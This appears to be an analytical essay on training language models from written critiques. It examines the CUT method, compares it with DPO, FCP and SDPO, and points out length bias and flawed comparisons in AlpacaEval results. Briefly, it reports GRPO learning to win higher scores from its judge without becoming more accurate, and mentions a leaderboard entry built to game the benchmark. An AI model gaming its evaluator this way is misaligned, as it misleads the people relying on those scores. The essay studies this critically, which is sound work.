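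| Model | TruthfulQA, final paper | AlpacaEval, final paper | AlpacaEval, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-13b | 45.44 | 81.09 | 81.09 |
| Offline CUT | 52.58 | 90.73 | 87.24 |
| Online, round 1 | 50.56 | 89.75 | 89.81 |
| Online, round 2 | 51.67 | 90.23 | 90.55 |
| Online, round 3 | 52.69 | 91.04 | 90.99 |
| Online, round 4 | 52.56 | 91.68 | 91.36 |
| Online, round 5 | 52.96 | 90.68 | 90.61 |

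In the final paper, the researchers write that the first online round beats offline training on both TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, and they infer that judgments of a model's own responses work better. But the paper's table shows offline training scoring higher on both. The claim was true of the results in the first version, and the researchers evidently kept it after the new loss raised the offline scores.

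The final results don't show that online judgments are better per example. Online training overtakes offline training on both measures only in round three, after 3,000 judgments, and its best AlpacaEval score is less than a point higher. Online judgments may still be more efficient, since GPT-4 found fault with fewer than 300 responses in the first round. Testing this would require equal numbers of critiques from the same judge, but Shepherd and the online data differ in number of critiques, instructions and judges.

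The AlpacaEval score peaks at 91.68 in round four and falls to 90.68 in round five. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may be too inaccurate to improve a model this strong, or that the model lacks knowledge, for example in mathematics and science, that criticism can't supply. Both explanations are plausible, but the score may simply have levelled off. The drop amounts to eight of the 805 instructions, about one standard error, and the model's TruthfulQA score was highest in round five.

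The paper's sample answers suggest fairly small changes from round to round. When asked what a short piece of LaTeX code would output, LLaMA2-chat invented a file name. The first round of training removed the invented name but also dropped most of the text that the code prints, and the fourth round restored that text. Another instruction asks for a Twitter bio. Xu and colleagues count the hashtags in the fourth-round answer as an improvement, but the original model's answer already had hashtags, which the first three rounds had removed. Every version of the bio is also far longer than Twitter's 160-character limit.

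A more serious problem is that GPT-4 both wrote the training judgments and picked the winners on AlpacaEval, so some of the rise from 81 to 91 could come from learning GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 does not score TruthfulQA, so the gain there is better evidence of real improvement. The online experiment also lacked a competing method. An obvious choice would have been fine-tuning on the responses that GPT-4 called perfect.

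### Replacing GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 was expensive, and relying on it assumes that a stronger model already exists. Xu and colleagues therefore used GPT-4's judgments to train their own judges from LLaMA2-chat, one on 3,000 examples and another on 5,000. Each judge wrote an assessment of a response and then labeled it perfect or not. The researchers then used CUT to train LLaMA2-chat-13b on 1,000 new responses with the judges' assessments.

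The judge trained on 5,000 examples raised TruthfulQA by 3.02 points and AlpacaEval by 4.17, roughly half the gains from one round with GPT-4. The paper's first version reported gains of 1.6 and 3.41. The judge trained on 3,000 examples was of little use.

Even the better judge made bad mistakes, and adding Shepherd's 1,317 examples to its training data made it worse. In one case, the judge rejected an answer of 100 and then gave 100 as the correct answer. A critique like this could lead CUT to penalise the right answer. Xu and colleagues suspect that Shepherd's maths and reasoning tasks were too hard for a 13-billion-parameter model. They recommend occasionally using human annotators to keep errors from accumulating.

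The trained judges also still depend on a stronger model, because they learned from thousands of GPT-4's judgments. A 2026 model would probably be a much better judge than either of them, but using one would be a different experiment. Xu and colleagues name dataset size as another limit. Their budget covered only several thousand judgments, so they could not establish how CUT scales beyond that.

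### How much of the gain is length?

AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge tends to choose longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, it chose the longer one 68% of the time, compared with 64% for human annotators, according to the project's documentation. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, not far below GPT-4's 69.2%. The developers also found that automatic judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy, and they caution on the leaderboard page that most of the instructions are simple.

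This matters for CUT because its training could easily make answers longer. A critique that a response is incomplete or gives no explanation makes an early ending more likely. If the training text includes the token that ends the response, CUT may therefore flag that token and lower its probability, and the model would learn to keep writing. Longer answers are sometimes better, but the judge may score them higher even when they aren't.

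Ai2's *Camels in a Changing Climate* had earlier reported that DPO significantly raised AlpacaEval scores and also made the answers longer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much length alone can change the score. It used AlpacaEval 2, a later version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself. Telling it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

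Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

Here θ_m and θ_b are the general quality of the tested model and the reference model, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and φ is the effect of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty d_x of each instruction. After fitting the regression, the method sets Δ to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 instructions to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers.

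With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompts. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Even so, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the highest length-controlled score on the official leaderboard belongs to an entry designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed.

Xu and colleagues used the original AlpacaEval without length control and did not report answer lengths. Some of their scores look too high for the models involved. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model with 1,317 examples of extra training appears to beat both ChatGPT (86.1) and Claude (88.4) on the original leaderboard. It seems more likely that the benchmark favors long, polished answers than that the model was better.

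Xu and colleagues released the fourth-round model from the first version as cut-13b, together with the script that generates its AlpacaEval answers. Readers can therefore compare the length of those answers with LLaMA2-chat's and compute a length-controlled score to see how much of the ten-point online gain remains.

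## Critiques compared with preference scores

CUT's results on Shepherd show how it compares with other ways of using judgments, but not whether judgments are more useful than scores. Xu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each instruction, with scores and written comments from GPT-4. They concluded that "judgments hold greater potential than rewards", but their experiment can't support that, mainly because the model they trained on preferences performed worse after training than before. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives better evidence, but for a narrower claim.

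### The UltraFeedback experiment

In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 instructions, each with four responses, and trained three models from LLaMA2-chat-13b. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses, so they formed every possible pair of responses to each instruction and dropped the ties. This left 4,972 of the 6,000 pairs.

One CUT model learned from UltraFeedback's own comments, which mostly praise what a response does well and so give CUT little help in finding faulty tokens. For the other, the researchers had GPT-4 write new judgments of the same responses. They told it to reply only "perfect" if a response had no faults, and otherwise to state exactly what was wrong.

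| Training | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA2-chat-13b) | 81.09 | 45.44 | 58.02 | 79.89 | 54.52 |
| DPO | 62.89 | 52.70 | 59.89 | 80.27 | 54.97 |
| CUT, original judgments | 83.19 | 50.48 | 58.70 | 77.92 | 54.30 |
| CUT, new critiques | 86.36 | 53.18 | 59.13 | 79.48 | 54.86 |

The final paper adds a second starting model and up to 3,000 instructions. With 1,000 instructions, CUT with new critiques beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 37.54 points for one starting model and 23.04 for the other. DPO was still slightly ahead on ARC and HellaSwag. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO has an advantage on these ranking tests because it trains on rankings.

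TruthfulQA is also a ranking test, and CUT narrowly wins it in the table. But it is a poor test here, because Ai2 found that UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA prompts and excluded the benchmark from its comparisons for that reason. Some of the gains in that column may come from training on the test questions.

CUT scores 23.47 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval in the table, mostly because DPO fell 18.20 points below the untrained model. CUT improved on the untrained model by 5.27 points, with 2.10 coming from UltraFeedback's own comments and 3.17 from new critiques, which were produced in an extra round of GPT-4 annotation that DPO didn't get. When both methods use only what UltraFeedback supplies, CUT still beats DPO on AlpacaEval but loses to it on all four ranking tests.

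Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a fair comparison is hard, because the two kinds of data differ in format and perhaps in quality.

Answer length may be another reason for the gap, because AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers. In the paper's samples, the CUT model gave ten tips when asked for help with handwriting, while the DPO model replied with a question about which aspect to work on. When asked how US states got their names, the CUT model went through the states, while the DPO model gave two examples. The judge also may not have checked the facts. The CUT model's list traces "Wyoming" to a Dakota word, but the name comes from the Delaware language. The third sample is better evidence of real improvement. The instruction was to write "Test", and the CUT model wrote exactly that, while the DPO model explained three meanings of the word.

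### A weak DPO baseline

Ai2 had already applied DPO with UltraFeedback to Llama 2 models, and the results were very different. Its Tülu 2 models are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on a large mix of instructions and answers. DPO then improved them at every size:

| Tülu 2 model | AlpacaEval before DPO | AlpacaEval after DPO | Answer length before | Answer length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 | 85.1 | 1,248 | 1,437 |
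| 13B | 78.9 | 89.5 | 1,034 | 1,414 |
| 70B | 86.6 | 95.1 | 1,011 | 1,414 |

Ai2's scores can't be compared directly with those in the CUT paper, but the changes in score can. Ai2 scored LLaMA2-chat-13b at 91.4 before further training, ten points above the figure in the CUT paper and about as high as CUT's best result. Different GPT-4 versions, prompt formats or length limits could contribute to the gap. Longer answers probably explain part of DPO's gain, and may explain part of CUT's.

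Other differences could have helped Ai2. It trained for three epochs on a filtered version of the whole dataset, while Xu and colleagues used pairs from only 1,000 instructions. Unlike LLaMA2-chat, Ai2's models also hadn't been through RLHF. These differences could explain a smaller gain for Xu and colleagues, but an 18-point loss is still surprising. Their ILF-DPO baseline had raised the same chat model's score by about two points with only 1,317 examples. If DPO on UltraFeedback had raised it as much, CUT's lead would have been about three points.

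The learning rate may have hurt DPO's results. Ai2 used 0.0000005 and describes such a low rate as necessary for stable DPO training. CUT's published commands use 0.0004, which is 800 times higher, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because CUT uses LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate than training all the weights. Xu and colleagues don't report a learning rate or β for DPO, but if they reused CUT's settings, the results could have been much worse. The pairs may also have been noisy, since any difference in score was enough to make one response "preferred".

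The experiment also doesn't really test rewards, because DPO uses only the order of two scores. A near-tie counts the same as a clear win. Reinforcement learning with PPO would use the size of the reward, but Xu and colleagues ran no RLHF or PPO baseline. They compared critiques with rankings, using a ranking method that had not worked properly.

The two methods also suit different data. DPO needs at least two responses to the same instruction and a way to tell which is better, but it doesn't need an explanation of the choice. CUT can learn from a single response, such as one a user has complained about, as long as the complaint names a fault. It has less to learn from when a response is just duller than another, because there may be no specific token at fault. The poor results with UltraFeedback's own comments show that the written feedback CUT learns from has to be criticism.

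### Asking for praised responses

A cleaner comparison would take the words and the scores from the same judge. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for reasoning problems, using GPT-5-nano to write feedback on each response and score it in the same reply. The paper's method, the feedback-conditional policy (FCP), learned from the written feedback, while the main method it was compared with, GRPO, learned from the scores. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

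FCP revives the hindsight objective: the model learns to produce each response, good or bad, with its feedback in the prompt. For a response y, an instruction x and feedback j, the ideal result of this training is

$$P(y \mid x, j) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(j \mid x, y)$$

where π₀ is the starting model. In other words, the trained model takes the responses that the starting model might have written and favours those likely to earn feedback j. At test time, Luo and colleagues put praise in the prompt, so the model favours responses that would earn praise.

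A second, online stage repeats this with the model's own responses. The model generates responses with praise in the prompt, GPT-5-nano writes feedback on them, and the model trains on the responses paired with that feedback instead of the praise. If GPT-5-nano judges a response to be bad, the model learns to associate it with criticism.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. Rejection sampling means fine-tuning only on correct answers.

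| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

FCP leads the best score-based method by 0.3 points in both columns, which is a tie. Training on written feedback therefore worked about as well as training on scores, on tasks where a score captures most of what matters. Late in training, GRPO received higher scores from GPT-5-nano without being more accurate, which suggests that it had partly learned to produce answers that the judge rates highly.

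Luo and colleagues did use scores and answer checking, despite their paper's title. They threw out problems that the model always got right or always got wrong, picked one correct and one incorrect response to each of the rest, and used the scores to choose which feedback counted as praise.

Their results help explain why hindsight did so badly in the CUT experiments. On one mathematics benchmark, the offline model got 68.5% right with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% before training. The model had evidently learned to distinguish good responses from bad ones. Shepherd contains no praised responses, so hindsight had no such contrast to learn from. However, all these prompts contained feedback, so the results don't show whether hindsight makes bad responses more likely when the prompt contains no judgment, which was the original objection to it.

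When praise in the feedback included remarks about conciseness, the model's responses kept getting shorter during online training and the loss became unstable. Casual feedback in the style of an ordinary user worked less well than a reviewer's comments, with 32.8% accuracy on mathematics compared with 35.3%.

### Self-distillation from feedback

FCP uses feedback to describe a whole response. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it to judge each token, which is closer to what CUT does. Their method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model answers a question and receives feedback f, such as an error message from running its code. The same model then goes over its answer again with the feedback in the prompt. It writes nothing new, but at each position it assigns new probabilities to every possible next token. Training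 pulls the probabilities without feedback toward those with it:

$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\;\big\|\;p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, f)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training treats the distribution with feedback as a fixed target, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback.

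CUT's detection step and SDPO both rerun a finished response with different text in the prompt, but a critique affects faulty tokens in opposite ways. CUT's prompt asks for a response that matches the critique, so the faulty token becomes more likely. SDPO's prompt presents the feedback as a comment on a failed attempt and asks for a correct solution, so the faulty token becomes less likely. Hübotter and colleagues don't cite the CUT paper, and the resemblance is no reason to assume they built on it.

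The beef problem illustrates the difference for a single token. The flawed response has "5" in its last sentence where it should have "20". The table uses invented probabilities and treats all remaining tokens as one. Its last two columns show how far each loss pushes a token's logit. The CUT column covers only the unlikelihood penalty, before weighting.

| Next token after "So" | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | CUT's push | SDPO's push |
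|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" (the mistake) | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| "4" (also wrong) | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.17 | −0.20 |
| "20" (correct) | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

Both methods make "5" less likely by a similar amount. With CUT, the wrong answer "4" gains the most probability. SDPO also lowers "4" and gives almost all of the gain to "20", because the critique shows that the calculation omits the pounds of beef. Hübotter and colleagues mostly use a symmetric variant of this loss for stability, which would change the exact numbers but not the target.

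SDPO also handles missed faults more safely. If the feedback doesn't change the probabilities at some position, the loss there is zero, so the model learns nothing from that position. CUT trains the model to repeat any unflagged token, even a faulty one.

SDPO's weakness is that the model has to work out the correction from the feedback. If the probability of "20" had stayed at 0.20 with the critique in the prompt, SDPO would have offered no better replacement than CUT. In a real example from the paper, Qwen3-8B wrote a function to list the numbers up to n and received the feedback "Don't include n." The probabilities changed at only a few tokens, in favor of a range that stopped before n.

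### SDPO against scores

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers appear to have trained and tested on the same questions, with half of the unit tests available during training. The results are therefore better evidence of how well each method learns a set of problems than of how well it solves new ones.

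The SDPO experiments also included a control that the CUT experiments lacked. SDPO normally gives each token its own training signal. One variant averaged these signals over the whole response, so that each response got a single number, as in GRPO. This variant still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO did. So the feedback helped even without token-level signals, and adding them helped further. This is much better evidence for learning from feedback than the UltraFeedback experiment.

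When the model had already solved a question in another attempt, SDPO also put that solution in the prompt. The trained model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. A good part of SDPO's success therefore comes from having a correct solution in the prompt, which a CUT-style critique need not contain.

The experiment also tested a method closely related to ILF, in which the model read the feedback, wrote new solutions and trained on the successful ones instead of matching probabilities token by token. This method reached 42.7%, barely better than GRPO, and needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO. The comparison supports Xu and colleagues' argument that learning from the original mistakes is better than imitating corrected responses.

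When the environment gave only scores, SDPO used successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. It averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on biology with both models tested.

Written feedback has its clearest advantage over scores when every attempt fails. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group average, so a group in which every answer scores zero provides no training signal. An error message still gives some information about what went wrong. On nine questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping the earlier feedback in the prompt.

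SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. LLaMA2-13b, which could barely follow instructions before training, might have been a poor candidate for SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues also leave open whether SDPO works for open-ended writing, where CUT made its largest gains.

### When feedback points to the right tokens

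Token-by-token learning is only useful if the feedback changes the right probabilities. Kara and Ersoy looked at how the form of the feedback affects this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems. In one condition, the feedback was a reference solution. In another, a 32-billion-parameter model went through the smaller model's answer step by step, copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and continued from there.

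| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 |
| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 56.67 |

The test set had only 30 problems, so the 13-point gap between the two kinds of feedback in the last column comes from four problems. Kara and Ersoy also used these problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. They chose hard problems because earlier work suggested that self-distillation has its biggest advantage on them. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are unreliable.

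In their plots of individual answers, the probabilities of the student's tokens fell sharply just after the mistake and rose in the correct steps before it when the feedback was a step-by-step critique. With a reference solution, they fell almost everywhere, even in an answer that was entirely correct. A reference solution is usually worded differently or solves the problem another way, so self-distillation penalises the student's correct steps for differing from it.

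Small changes to the critique also mattered. When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the wrong tokens became more likely, probably because language models tend to copy text from their prompts. When the critic said the solution was correct without repeating it, the probabilities of the solution's tokens fell. The best results came from repeating the correct steps and leaving out the wrong one.

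Critiques of this kind are hard to produce. The critic in this study was far larger than the student, had the reference solution and wrote a new critique for every attempt, whereas a reference solution can be reused. A one-line critique like the one in the beef example neither repeats the correct steps nor supplies the rest of the solution, so SDPO might well penalise good tokens if that critique were its only feedback. CUT may be less prone to this problem because it compares two prompts that both contain a judgment, so any change in wording that both judgments cause would cancel out. This is a guess, since neither Hübotter and colleagues nor Kara and Ersoy included CUT in their experiments.
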